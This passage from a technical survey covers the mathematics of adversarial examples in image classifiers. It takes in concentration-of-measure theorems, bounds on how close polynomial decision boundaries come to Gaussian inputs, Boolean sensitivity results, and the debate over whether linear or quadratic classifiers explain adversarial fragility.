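This is the prediction-change definition, which doesn't refer to a true label. At ε = 2L, the guarantee is 83%. If the images are scaled to the same average length as the latent vectors, that length is about √n. With L = 1, a change of 2L is then about a fifth of that length for n = 100 and a fiftieth for n = 10,000.

The generator can also produce the changed image, so the theorem does not depend on moving away from the data. The bound can be exact when the boundary is flat in latent space. That boundary may be very curved in pixel space, so the theorem does not imply that linear image classifiers are the most robust.

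A similar argument is relevant to the 2013 finding that adversarial examples transfer between networks. Suppose two classifiers disagree on a share δ of the images, and each label's share plus δ is at most one half. Then the guaranteed share of images for which a single change alters both classifiers' labels is only 2δ lower than the guarantee for one classifier. With ε = 2L and 5% disagreement, it is still 73%.

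Fawzi and colleagues compared the bound with trained networks on images of house numbers and on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. For CIFAR-10, the theory guarantees that changes of at most 10% of an image's length can alter the label of a quarter of images. Changes of about 0.02% were enough for ordinary networks, and 0.2% for a network with adversarial training, which learns from attacked images. The gap was much narrower in the latent space, where the theoretical limit was 1.6% and changes of 0.25% to 0.36% were enough for the networks. Geometry could explain a good part of the fragility in the latent space, but the bound leaves nearly all of the fragility to pixel changes unexplained, perhaps partly because the estimate of the generator's smoothness is too cautious.

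The theorem also applies to people, since human judgement is a classifier too. If natural images came from a very smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space, small changes would alter what people see in most of them. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision resists small changes, natural images can't come from such a generator.

### Real images are not spread out

The main objection to applying these theorems to photographs is that photographs do not fill the input space. The cube theorem is very sensitive to this. If a class is spread evenly over a smaller cube, in which each of the 3072 values covers 90% of its range, its density is (1/0.9)³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴¹, times the uniform density on the full cube. The theorem then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 10. Photographs are far more concentrated than this, because neighbouring pixels are so similar.

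The theorem also limits how much of the cube a classifier can label robustly. If a classifier gives a label to at most half of the cube, then less than seven millionths of the cube has that label and keeps it under every L2 change of up to 1.74, which is the size of changing all 3072 values by 8/255. This limit does not rule out a classifier that is robust on photographs, because they fill a much smaller fraction of the cube.

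*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* describes how *Adversarial Examples Might Be Avoidable*, by Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), develops this point. A class is localised if nearly all of its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as n grows. Robustness requires at least one class to be localised, at a rate that depends on the size of the perturbations. This isn't sufficient, because two localised classes can still lie side by side. Pal, Sulam and Vidal add a condition that keeps the classes apart, and prove that a robust classifier then exists.

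In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) reach a similar conclusion for data in which each class lies on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. A point x′ is adversarial if it lies within ε of a class's surface but gets another label. They define the decision axis as the set of points whose nearest data points belong to two or more classes. If ε is smaller than the least distance from the data to this axis, a classifier with the axis as its boundary correctly labels every point within ε of the data. For the two spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, the L2 decision axis is the sphere of radius 1.15.

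As in Tanay and Griffin's explanation, the errors lie just off the data surface. The danger grows with the codimension, the number of dimensions of the input space minus that of the data, because there are more directions off the surface. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the safest boundary depends on how distance is measured. For the two spheres with n = 500, their construction gives a boundary that is best for L-infinity but comes within 0.033 of the inner sphere in L2, where a distance of 0.15 is possible.

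Real data can behave very differently from points on the sphere, as MNIST shows. Gilmer and colleagues took the direction in which the digits vary most and cut off the outermost 1% of images with a hyperplane. If a classifier erred exactly on that side, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error would be 6.59, more than half the distance between two random points of the cube. A convolutional network that they trained had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. When they instead cut along a direction in which the digits hardly vary, the region cut off contained just 0.01% of the images, but the average distance to it was only 0.084. On the sphere all directions are alike, so the average distance to a cap depends only on the cap's size. For real images, the direction of a flat boundary can affect this distance far more than the error rate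 does.

A high pixel count does not by itself cause adversarial examples either. Shafahi and colleagues considered enlarging every MNIST digit by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. They proved that the L2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by exactly a factor of b. The image's L2 norm grows by the same factor, so the enlarged digits are neither easier nor harder to defend. Ordinary networks did become easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but with adversarial training, the change needed to fool them roughly doubled when the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts.

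*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, from June 2026, tested the assumption that data is spread out, using photographs of seeds and food and AI-generated pictures. For each class, it computed the volume of a box fitted around the images and aligned with the directions in which they vary. At 32 by 32 pixels, the average for the seed classes corresponds to a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷, and the boxes shrank faster than exponentially as the resolution rose. For a class that concentrated, the cube theorem gives no guarantee unless the L2 change exceeds 28, more than the distance between two random points.

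These volumes are rough estimates. The method needs more images than dimensions, so the experiment expanded a few hundred originals per class into at least 30,000 images by flipping, cropping and filtering them. These copies may miss much of the variety of real images. But the estimates would have to be wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude for the theorem to be useful at the distances that matter.

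The same study found that attacks nevertheless become easier at higher resolution. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the mean squared change per value that fooled the most robust model on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the generated pictures. The number of values rose 39-fold, so the total L2 distance increased by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.7. It could have increased by a factor of 6.25 if the larger images had been mere enlargements. The concentration theorems don't explain why the increase was so much smaller, and the study doesn't establish whether the cause lies in the geometry, the image data or the networks.

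### What survives of the inevitability claim

For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, any classifier with a fixed nonzero error rate has errors near almost every input, no matter how simple or complicated the classifier is. None of these theorems proves the same for photographs, but the counterarguments do not show that robust image classifiers are achievable in practice. A decision boundary far from all the data may exist without any known training method finding it, and nobody has measured the gaps between real image classes well enough to say how far from the data it could be.

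The theorems do apply to the cube as a whole, wherever the photographs are, because random points of the cube are evenly spread by definition. If a region fills 1% of the cube, such as the inputs that a network wrongly calls "truck" under some rule for the true labels, at least 99% of the cube lies within an L2 distance of 1.86 of that region. This is about a twelfth of the distance between two random points. But the remaining 1% is easily large enough to contain every photograph.

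## How the degree of a polynomial limits the share of inputs near its boundary

Concentration of measure implies that nearly every input has an error nearby, but only at L2 distances comparable to the spread of the data in a single direction. At shorter distances, the shape of the decision boundary matters. A polynomial classifier of degree k changes its label at most k times along any straight line, which suggests that a low-degree boundary can't pass very close to most inputs.

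The cleanest results are for Gaussian inputs, whose n coordinates are independent standard normal variables. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) defines the boundary volume as the share of inputs within L2 distance ε of a point that the classifier labels differently. This measures closeness to changes of label, which need not be errors. If the classifier is the sign of a polynomial of degree k and the true label is the sign of a polynomial of degree j, the classifier errs where the product of the two polynomials is negative. The edge of the error set is then part of the zero set of a polynomial of degree j + k, so upper limits on the share of inputs near a zero set also apply to the share near the edge of the error set, with j + k in place of k.

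### One hyperplane and ten

The distance from a Gaussian input to a hyperplane through the centre is the absolute value of a standard normal variable, in any dimension n. The share of inputs within ε of the hyperplane is therefore at most 2ε/√(2π), or about 0.8ε, which is 8% at ε = 0.1.

Now take ten parallel hyperplanes, at x₁ = ±0.1, ±0.3, ±0.5, ±0.7 and ±0.9. They form the boundary of the degree-10 polynomial

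(x₁² − 0.01)(x₁² − 0.09)(x₁² − 0.25)(x₁² − 0.49)(x₁² − 0.81).

The strips within 0.1 of each of the ten hyperplanes join up and cover everything from x₁ = −1 to x₁ = 1, which is 68% of inputs. The strip around the single hyperplane covers the same 68% at ε = 1, which is still small compared with the typical input length of √n, or about 55 for n = 3072. Raising the degree from 1 to 10 therefore makes the required distance ten times shorter. In general, k evenly spaced parallel hyperplanes can come within 0.67/k of half the inputs.

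The hyperplanes don't have to be parallel. Lange and Vasilyan use x₁x₂⋯x_k, the same product as in the smallest checkerboard. For large k, about 55% of inputs lie within 1/k of the boundary, where the product is zero. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1 the share is 56%, less than for the parallel hyperplanes because the strips overlap. For any k hyperplanes the share is at most 0.8kε, since the strips together hold no more than the sum of their separate shares. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, add up shares in the same way for any classifier that combines the answers of several simpler ones. Curved boundaries need a different argument.

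### Gaussian surface area

The Gaussian surface area Γ of a boundary is its total area, with each patch counted in proportion to the density of Gaussian inputs there. For reasonably smooth boundaries, it is also the limit of

(share of inputs within δ of the boundary) / 2δ

as δ shrinks to zero. When ε is small enough, the share within ε is therefore about 2εΓ. A hyperplane through the centre has Γ = 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The ten parallel hyperplanes have Γ = 3.42, and here 2εΓ already gives the correct 68% at ε = 0.1.

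Kane (2009), in *The Gaussian Surface Area and Noise Sensitivity of Degree-d Polynomials*, proved that every polynomial classifier of degree k has

Γ ≤ k/√(2π),

however many dimensions there are. For degree 10 the limit is 3.99. Any k distinct hyperplanes through the centre reach the limit exactly, because their areas add up and the places where they cross have no area. *The estimates for Boolean surface area of polynomial threshold functions* (2026) also describes the bound as sharp, including the constant.

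The proof applies the limit on label flips to a closed curve instead of a line. Take two independent standard Gaussian inputs X and Y and the curve cos(φ)X + sin(φ)Y, where φ runs from 0 to 2π. Each point on the curve is also a standard Gaussian input, and a polynomial of degree k changes sign at most 2k times around the curve. Two points separated by an angle θ have the same joint distribution wherever they are on the curve, so we can choose their position at random. The chance that they have different labels is then at most 2k·θ/(2π) = kθ/π.

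Kane next compares X with X + εY. The second point is slightly longer than a standard Gaussian input, and allowing for this adds a term, so the chance of a changed label is at most

kε/π + (kε²/4)·√(n/π).

For a smooth boundary and very small ε, this chance is also about 2εΓ/√(2π), since the noise changes the label when its component towards the boundary exceeds the input's distance from the boundary. Solving 2εΓ/√(2π) ≤ kε/π for Γ gives Γ ≤ k/√(2π), which confirms the constant. The second term is negligible as ε approaches zero because it shrinks like ε², but it is smaller than the first only when ε is below about 2.3/√n.

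### Random changes are not worst-case changes

A classifier's noise sensitivity is the chance that a random change to an input alters its label. Kane proved that this chance is at most kθ/π for every angle θ. This bound doesn't limit the share of inputs for which at least one change of the same length would alter the label.

Random changes and changes aimed straight at the boundary differ in scale by a factor of √n. For n = 3072, a random change at an angle of 0.1 has length 5.5, but its component towards any one hyperplane is only about 0.1. If the boundary is a single central hyperplane, this random change alters the label of 3.2% of inputs. An aimed change of length 0.1 can alter the label of 8%, and one of length 5.5 can alter the label of all but about three inputs in a hundred million. For any smooth boundary, in the limit of small changes, random changes √n times as long as aimed ones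 alter 40% as many labels.

A classifier can also have almost no noise sensitivity while its boundary passes near many inputs. The earlier construction of pockets in image space works in the plane too. Placing a centre at every point whose two coordinates are both among −0.9, −0.7, ..., 0.9 gives a polynomial of degree 20 that is negative only in 100 small pockets. The smaller the constant r that sets the pockets' size, the less likely random noise is to land in one. But about 37% of Gaussian inputs still lie within 0.1 of a pocket's centre, so an attacker who knows where the pockets are can move any of these inputs into one with a change of at most 0.1.

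The pockets also show that surface area alone cannot bound the share of inputs near the boundary at a fixed ε. As r goes to zero, so do the pockets' total boundary length and Γ. The estimate 2εΓ therefore approaches zero too, even though the true share at ε = 0.1 is at least 37%.

### Bounds for a fixed distance

Geometers call the set of points within ε of a surface a tube. Lotz (2012), in *On the volume of tubular neighborhoods of real algebraic varieties*, bounded the volume of tubes around the zero sets of polynomials for every ε. His inputs are spread evenly through a ball of radius σ, and the polynomial's slope must be nonzero everywhere on its zero set. For a single polynomial of degree k, the sum in his theorem simplifies, and the share of inputs within ε of the zero set is at most

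4·[(1 + (2k + 1)ε/σ)^n − (1 + ε/σ)^n].

For small ε, the bound is about 8knε/σ, which is proportional to the degree k and the number of dimensions n. As ε grows, higher powers of knε/σ dominate.

Lotz starts from Hermann Weyl's formula for the volume of a thin tube, a sum of powers of ε whose coefficients depend on the area and curvature of the surface. He then cuts the surface with random flat slices. In a slice of dimension j, he bounds the coefficient of ε^j by counting the points where the surface faces a given direction. A polynomial of degree k has at most (2k)^j such points. The pockets in the plane illustrate the case j = 2. Each of the (k/2)² pockets is surrounded by a disc of area πε², so the tube's area is proportional to k²ε² even as the term in ε vanishes.

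An earlier bound by Richard Wongkew, reproduced in *Volume estimates of sublevel sets of real polynomials* (2017), has the same powers of k and ε, but its constants depend on n and are not specified. *Covering Number of Real Algebraic Varieties and Beyond* (2023) extends tube bounds to sets defined by polynomial inequalities as well as equations.

Lotz's bound has a factor of n that Kane's lacks, which may look like a weakness of the proof. Setting σ = √n makes the two comparable, because each coordinate then has a variance of about 1, as in the Gaussian case. For n = 3072 and a flat boundary, Lotz's bound is then below 100% only when ε is under 0.0018. About 0.15% of inputs lie within that distance of a hyperplane through the center.

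Some boundaries are that much closer to inputs in a ball, though. In high dimension, nearly all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface. The concentric sphere of radius σ − 0.05, which is the boundary of a degree-2 polynomial, lies within 0.05 of 99.6% of the points in the ball. For Gaussian inputs, no sphere around the centre is within 0.05 of more than about 6% of them. The lengths of Gaussian inputs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.7, while those of points in the ball vary by only about σ/n, or 0.018. So the share of inputs that a boundary of given degree can approach depends on how the inputs are distributed, even when the individual coordinates have similar distributions.

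For Gaussian inputs, there is a bound at fixed ε that doesn't depend on n. It follows from a lemma that Kelley and Meka (2021) proved in *Random restrictions and PRGs for PTFs in Gaussian Space* to design pseudorandom generators. The size of a polynomial's derivatives of order i is defined as the square root of the sum of their squares, with the polynomial's own value counted as order zero. For any δ, at a share of at least 1 − δ of Gaussian inputs, the derivatives of each order are at most Ck³/δ times as large as those of the order below, where C is a constant.

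A Taylor expansion turns this into a statement about worst-case changes. At such an input x, a change of length ε alters p(x) by at most

|p(x)|·(e^t − 1), with t = Ck³ε/δ.

If t is below 0.69, the alteration is smaller than |p(x)|, so it can't change the sign. Choosing δ just large enough to keep t below 0.69 shows that the share of inputs within ε of the boundary is at most about 1.5·C·k³ε.

A boundary of degree k can lie within a distance ε of half of all Gaussian inputs only if ε is at least of order 1/k³. Parallel hyperplanes achieve this at ε = 0.67/k, and the two results leave open what happens between these distances. Kelley and Meka note that their lemma can be improved by at most a factor of k², because the derivatives of x₁^k already grow in proportion to k. The degree needed to be close to most inputs rises as ε shrinks. A single hyperplane is enough at ε = 1, but ε = 0.001 requires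 a much higher degree.

### Strings of bits

The same trade-off appears for strings of n bits, with distance again counted in flips. Parity labels a string by whether its number of ones is odd or even, so flipping any one bit changes the label. A polynomial classifier needs degree n to compute parity, because averaging the polynomial over all orderings of the bits gives a polynomial of no higher degree in the number of ones alone, and this new polynomial must change sign n times.

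Majority, which labels a string by whether it has more ones than zeros, has degree 1. For n = 101, one flip can change the label only for the 16% or so of strings with 50 or 51 ones. But the number of ones has a standard deviation of only about 5, so most strings are not much further away. The average number of flips required is 4.5, and ten flips, about √n, are enough for 95% of strings. The flips have to be well chosen, because ten random flips change the majority in only about 20% of cases.

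Some classifiers fall between majority and parity because their label alternates only over the middle values of the number of ones. For n = 101, a classifier of degree 9 can alternate at every step from 46 ones to 55 ones, which puts 68% of strings one flip away from a different label. Degree 19 can raise this share to 95%. These classifiers are the counterpart of the parallel hyperplanes, and a degree of order √n is enough to put most strings next to the boundary.

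*Open Problems in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) lists a conjecture by Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial that, for each degree, this alternating pattern has the highest possible average sensitivity. The sensitivity of a string is the number of its bits that would change the label if flipped alone. On n = 101 bits, the average is 101 for parity and 8.0, or about 0.8√n, for majority. Counterexamples to the exact conjecture have since appeared, but *The Correct Exponent for the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture* (Kane, 2012) proved that for any fixed degree the conjecture gives the right power of n, √n.

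Average sensitivity is the mean number of sensitive bits per string, so it can differ from the share of strings near the boundary. Majority's average is 8.0 because 16% of strings have 51 sensitive bits each and the rest have none. Bounds on the average mainly limit how often random bit flips change the output, much as bounds on noise sensitivity do for random perturbations of Gaussian inputs. The proof for Gaussian inputs doesn't carry over directly to bits because it relies on rotational symmetry, which strings of bits lack.

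### Applications to robust classifiers

A few theoretical papers use these ideas to study adversarial robustness. *Reverse Euclidean and Gaussian isoperimetric inequalities for parallel sets with applications* (2020) bounds the Gaussian surface area of sets that consist of all points within a fixed distance of some smaller set. It uses the bound to find how many samples are enough to estimate the error rate under attack when the data has added Gaussian noise.

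Lange and Vasilyan start from a standard method for learning a linear rule from partly mislabelled data. It fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies each input by the polynomial's sign. To get within η of the lowest error rate that any linear classifier achieves, the method uses a degree of about 1/η², ignoring logarithmic factors, which is roughly 100 for η = 0.1. A classifier of this degree can have more than half of Gaussian inputs within 0.01 of its boundary, compared with 0.8% for a linear one. The method controls the error rate but does not limit the share of inputs near the boundary.

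One remedy limits the classifier's noise sensitivity during fitting and then corrects the fitted classifier. For each input, a corrector estimates how often random noise changes the label, and switches the label if this happens most of the time. This removes small pockets but leaves a flat boundary intact, since noise moves an input across a flat boundary at most half the time. The corrected classifier has a boundary volume of order ε + η, close to that of a linear classifier when η is small. But the corrector doesn't distinguish a harmful pocket from a thin region that belongs to the true rule. If the true rule gives one label to a narrow band between two parallel hyperplanes and another label everywhere else, the corrector erases the band.

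Lange and colleagues removed the restriction to linear rules. They consider all classifiers for which the share of Gaussian inputs within ε of the boundary is at most Kε. This bound must hold at every distance ε, whereas surface area describes only the limit of small ε. For a ball, K is at most a constant that does not depend on the dimension. For a region cut out by m hyperplanes (m ≥ 2), K is at most of order √(log m), so a boundary can have many flat faces without being near many inputs. Their algorithm finds a classifier whose error rate is within η of the best in this class, and the share of inputs within ε of that classifier's boundary is also of order Kε.

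Computing how much a polynomial can vary within a distance ε of an input is intractable in general, so the algorithm fits a polynomial with an extra variable, a, that represents distance. It requires the polynomial to change at least as fast with a as with any movement of the input. The values at a = −ε and a = ε then bracket every value of the classifier's score within ε of the input. The algorithm enforces this requirement only approximately, and it smooths the polynomial to keep exceptions rare.

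The result shows that, for Gaussian inputs, accuracy and robustness need not conflict within this class, but the training method is too slow to be practical. When Kε is at most about η, the running time is roughly n raised to the power K²/η², again ignoring logarithmic factors. With n = 3072, K = 1 and η = 0.1, that is about 10³⁴⁹ steps.

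## What is proved about linear and quadratic classifiers

The boundary of a low-degree polynomial classifier can't come very close to most Gaussian inputs, but it can pass close to the images the classifier is given. Researchers have disagreed since 2014 about whether classifiers have such nearby boundaries because they are too complicated or too simple. Szegedy and colleagues suggested strong non-linearity as the cause, and Goodfellow and colleagues replied that linear behaviour is enough to cause the problem. Tanay and Griffin suspected overfitting. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2017), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, concluded that classifiers are not flexible enough for their tasks. Linear and quadratic classifiers are simple enough for proofs to settle parts of this dispute.

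### Small changes that add up

The score of a linear classifier is w·x + b, where w is a list of n weights, w·x is the sum of the coordinates of x after multiplying each by its weight, and b is a constant. Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by at most ε and wants to raise the score. The best strategy is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. This change is ε·sign(w), and it raises the score by

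ε·m·n,

where m is the mean absolute weight. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that ε, the L-infinity size of the change, stays the same as n grows, while the effect on the score grows in proportion to n. Many changes that are each too small to notice can therefore add up to a large change in the score.

Random changes of ε up or down in each input coordinate mostly cancel out. If all n weights have the same magnitude, these changes typically affect the score √n times less than the worst-case choice of signs does.

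Goodfellow and colleagues used the same idea to attack neural networks. Their fast gradient sign method calculates how the training loss responds to a small change in each input coordinate, then moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier with two classes, no other change of at most ε per coordinate raises the loss more. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the method raised the error rate of a linear 3-versus-7 classifier from 1.6% to 99%. A network with hidden layers misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

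Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks that divide the input space into pieces and have a linear score on each. Inputs and their adversarial examples lay on different pieces, and the score bent more often along the attack's direction than along a random one. The study concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result rules out exact linearity, but the number of bends doesn't show how sharp they are. A score can bend many times and still rise almost steadily, in which case the attack would work much as Goodfellow and colleagues describe.

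### Whether the score grows as well

Tanay and Griffin object that the comparison leaves out the original score, w·x. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as n grows, this score also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio between the attack's effect and the score stays the same.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies n by 51. They filled in the new pixels by interpolation and added a little noise at both sizes. At each size they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained to keep the examples of both classes far from its boundary, and its error rate was 2.7% both times. The extra dimensions did not make the digits easier to attack. Fooling the SVM on 99% of the test digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel (root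 mean square) in both cases.

Both arguments are correct under different assumptions about how the evidence for a class is spread over the coordinates. Suppose every coordinate averages μ in one class and −μ in the other, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and all the weights are equal. A change of μ in every coordinate then takes a typical input to the boundary, whatever the number of coordinates n, which agrees with Tanay and Griffin. But the error rate depends on μ√n, and keeping it at 0.13% requires μ = 3/√n, which is 0.107 for n = 784 and 0.015 for n = 40,000. If the same total evidence is spread over more coordinates, an equally accurate linear classifier is easier to fool, as Goodfellow and colleagues argue. Enlarging a digit doesn't reduce the evidence per pixel, because each new pixel differs between the classes about as much as its neighbours do.

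Tanay and Griffin also constructed images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, and its left half is random noise. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Moving an image to the classifier's decision boundary turns the right half grey, and a person would also find that image ambiguous.

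If two classes are equally common and a linear classifier makes no errors, the average L-infinity distance from an input to the decision boundary is at most half the largest difference between the class means in any coordinate. The distance from x to the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Averaged over both classes, this equals half of a weighted average of the differences between the class means in each coordinate, which gives the limit. The limit is 0.5 for the half-noise images, where the trained SVM reaches it, and μ for the example with Gaussian noise. Small differences between the class means lower the limit, but high dimension alone does not.

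The linear explanation also leaves a difference in appearance unexplained. The changes that fool a linear classifier on 3s and 7s are visible and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool a deep network on photographs look like faint static. Tanay and Griffin therefore doubt that the two kinds of change have the same cause.

### Boundary tilting

The alternative starts from the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives each input the label of the class whose mean image is closer. Its boundary is the hyperplane that bisects the line segment between the two means at right angles. The deviation angle δ of any other linear classifier is the angle between its weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier. Tilting the boundary by δ about the midpoint between the means multiplies its distance from each mean by cos δ, which is 0.16 at 81 degrees.

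A boundary can tilt this far without changing many labels if it tilts towards a direction in which the data hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin give an example with Gaussian data whose variance is 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁶ in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the second direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of inputs. If the class means differ only in the first direction, the tilt brings them about six times closer to the boundary.

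Fitting a few training examples that are hard to classify can cause such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their half-noise images with images of pure noise, so no classifier could have an error rate below 2.5%. An SVM with regularisation, which tolerates some training errors in return for smaller weights, had a deviation angle of about 3 degrees. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every training image and had a deviation angle of 87 degrees. Barely visible changes that looked like noise could then fool it, although it was still linear.

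The MNIST 3s and 7s gave a similar result. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularisation by a factor of a million, the deviation angle rose from about 4 to 83 degrees, and the test error was lowest at an intermediate angle. Some tilt therefore makes the classifier more accurate, and Tanay and Griffin attribute the adversarial examples that come with it to the limited expressiveness of linear models. Further tilt only fits chance patterns in the training data. They suspect that deep networks overfit in the same way, because the changes that fool these networks also look like noise, but this resemblance is weak evidence that the cause is the same.

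In one test, the digits were rescaled before training so that every direction of variation had the same spread. Some of these directions contained only numerical rounding errors, which the rescaling greatly magnified. The resulting linear classifier had a test error of 1.5%, yet an L2 change of order 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to alter the label it gave an image. Random changes could alter the label too. A polynomial of degree 1 can therefore misclassify a point very close to nearly every image in a data set. But its boundary is still a single hyperplane, and a random point of the cube is on average more than 0.2 away from any hyperplane.

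### Vertical and horizontal lines

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard compare what linear and quadratic classifiers can achieve on the same task. They measure a classifier's robustness as the average L2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. This is a prediction-change measure, so it doesn't depend on the true labels.

The example uses square images with √n pixels on each side. Each image contains one vertical or horizontal line that runs from edge to edge. In a vertical-line image, pixels on the line have the value 1 + a and all others have the value a, where a is a small positive number. In a horizontal-line image, these values are 1 − a and −a. Vertical-line images are therefore brighter overall, by an amount that a person would hardly notice.

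A linear classifier can use this brightness difference. The score

(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_n)/√n − 1

is a√n for every vertical line and −a√n for every horizontal one, so the classifier makes no errors. Its weights form a list with L2 length 1, which means that the size of the score equals the distance to the boundary. With a = 0.1/√n, that distance is 0.1 for images of any size. Subtracting a from every pixel of a vertical-line image is enough to reach the boundary, and the line remains as clear as before.

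A quadratic classifier can use the line's direction instead. For n = 4, let x₁ and x₂ be the left column and x₃ and x₄ the right column, with x₁ and x₃ at the top. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard use the score

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄,

which adds the products of pixels in the same column and subtracts the products of pixels in the same row. It equals 1 for both vertical lines and −1 for both horizontal ones. It also factors into (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), so adding the same amount to every pixel has no effect.

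An attacker can make this score zero only by making x₁ equal x₄ or x₂ equal x₃. The smallest change that does this moves two opposite pixels by 1/2 each, an L2 distance of 1/√2, or about 0.71. An image that began with a bright left column then has one bright corner, one dark corner and two grey ones, and looks as much like a horizontal line as a vertical one. When a = 0.05, the linear classifier changes its label at an L2 distance of 0.1, about a seventh as far.

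The same approach works for larger images. Subtracting the sum of the squared row totals from the sum of the squared column totals gives a score of n − √n for vertical lines and −(n − √n) for horizontal ones. The distance to the boundary is √((√n − 1)/2), or 1.4 for n = 25 and about 5 for n = 2500. No accurate classifier of any degree could do noticeably better. When a is tiny, a vertical-line image and a horizontal-line image are √(2(√n − 1)) apart. The boundary must pass between them, so their average distance from it is at most half of this, which is the distance the quadratic classifier achieves.

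### From a small score to a short distance

To turn the example into theorems, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard use an inequality that bounds the distance to the boundary by a power of the score f(x):

distance from x to the boundary ≤ τ·|f(x)|^γ,

for some constants τ > 0 and γ between 0 and 1. Petersen and Zech's guarantee works the other way round, since it uses a large score to show that the boundary is far away. Here, a small score shows that the boundary is near. Stanisław Łojasiewicz and later mathematicians proved inequalities of this kind for all analytic functions on a bounded region, but explicit constants are available for only some classes of functions.

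For a linear classifier, the distance is exactly |f(x)| divided by the L2 length of w, so γ = 1. The quadratic case in the paper covers polynomials in which every term has degree 2. After a suitable rotation, which doesn't affect L2 distances, such a polynomial has the form

f(x) = λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + … + λ_n·x_n².

Suppose f(x) is positive and the most negative coefficient is λ_n = −ν. Moving x_n away from zero by √(f(x)/ν) increases its square by at least f(x)/ν. The score then falls by at least f(x), to zero or below, so the boundary is within √(f(x)/ν) of x, and γ = 1/2. On the four-pixel images, this argument gives an upper bound of 1 on the distance to the boundary, compared with the true distance of 0.71.

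The next step is to average over the inputs. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that the classifier makes no errors. The average size of the score is then half the difference between the mean scores of the two classes. Since γ is at most 1, the average of |f(x)|^γ is no larger than the average of |f(x)| raised to the power γ. The robustness is therefore at most

τ·(half the difference between the mean scores)^γ.

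If the classifier has an error rate R, the quantity in brackets grows by at most 2R times the largest possible score.

The mean score of a linear classifier depends on a class only through its mean image. Let D be the L2 distance between the two class means, and M the largest L2 length of any input. The limit for linear classifiers is then

D/2 + 4MR.

If the boundary passes through the origin, 2MR can replace 4MR. For the line images, D = 2a√n, so an accurate linear classifier has robustness of at most a√n. The brightness classifier reaches this limit, so it is the most robust accurate linear classifier for these images. If a = 0, the two class means coincide and no linear classifier can separate the classes.

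The mean score of a quadratic classifier depends on the means of the products x_i·x_j, which are the second moments of the data. Let S be the n by n table of differences between these means in the two classes, and let ‖S‖ be its nuclear norm, the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard also limit how lopsided the classifier can be. The largest positive and the most negative of the coefficients λ₁, …, λ_n can differ in size by at most a factor K. The robustness is then at most

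√(K·(‖S‖/2 + 2M²R)).

The published limit is twice as large because its proof averages separately over the correct and incorrect inputs of each class. A single average over all inputs, as above, avoids the extra factor. (The paper also has M where the last term requires M², but the two agree if M = 1.)

For the four-pixel line images, ‖S‖ = 2 + 8a. With a = 0.05 and no errors, the linear limit is 0.1 and the quadratic limit is about 1.1, or 2.2 in the published version. No accurate classifier can do better than about 0.71 on these images, so even the quadratic limit of 1.1 is loose.

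The limits are most informative when a classifier makes few errors. For images scaled to length 1, an error rate of 1% adds at most 0.04 to the linear limit. In the quadratic limit the error rate is under a square root, so with K = 1 and the same error rate, the limit on robustness is at least 0.14 even if the two classes have identical second moments.

For many visual tasks, the linear limit is low because the same kind of object can appear in many positions. This makes the mean images of two classes similar, so D is small. A linear classifier may still achieve high accuracy by using a faint difference between the classes, but the limit implies that small changes can erase that difference.

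### Random noise and linear classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard also proved how much better linear classifiers withstand random noise. For each input, consider random changes of a fixed length in all directions, and find the length at which a share q of them alters the label. Averaged over the inputs, for q below 1/12, this length is between

√n/√(2·ln(2/q)) and √n/√(1 − 12q)

times the robustness to aimed changes. For n = 2500 and q = 1%, these factors are 15 and 53. The actual factor is about 21.5, because only 1% of random changes have a component towards the boundary greater than 2.33/√n times their length.

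The random changes that cross a flat boundary form a cap on the sphere around the input, so the proof uses bounds on the areas of caps. A similar factor of √n appeared in the previous section for Gaussian inputs near any smooth boundary, but only for very small changes. This theorem requires a flat boundary but holds at every distance and for any distribution of inputs.

A single flat boundary can leave a classifier vulnerable to small aimed changes but robust to most random noise. This result weakens one reason for believing in densely scattered pockets of error, which is that they would explain why random noise harms networks so little. On the line images with n = 2500, an aimed change of length 0.1 changes the brightness classifier's label, while only 1% of random changes of length 2.15 do.

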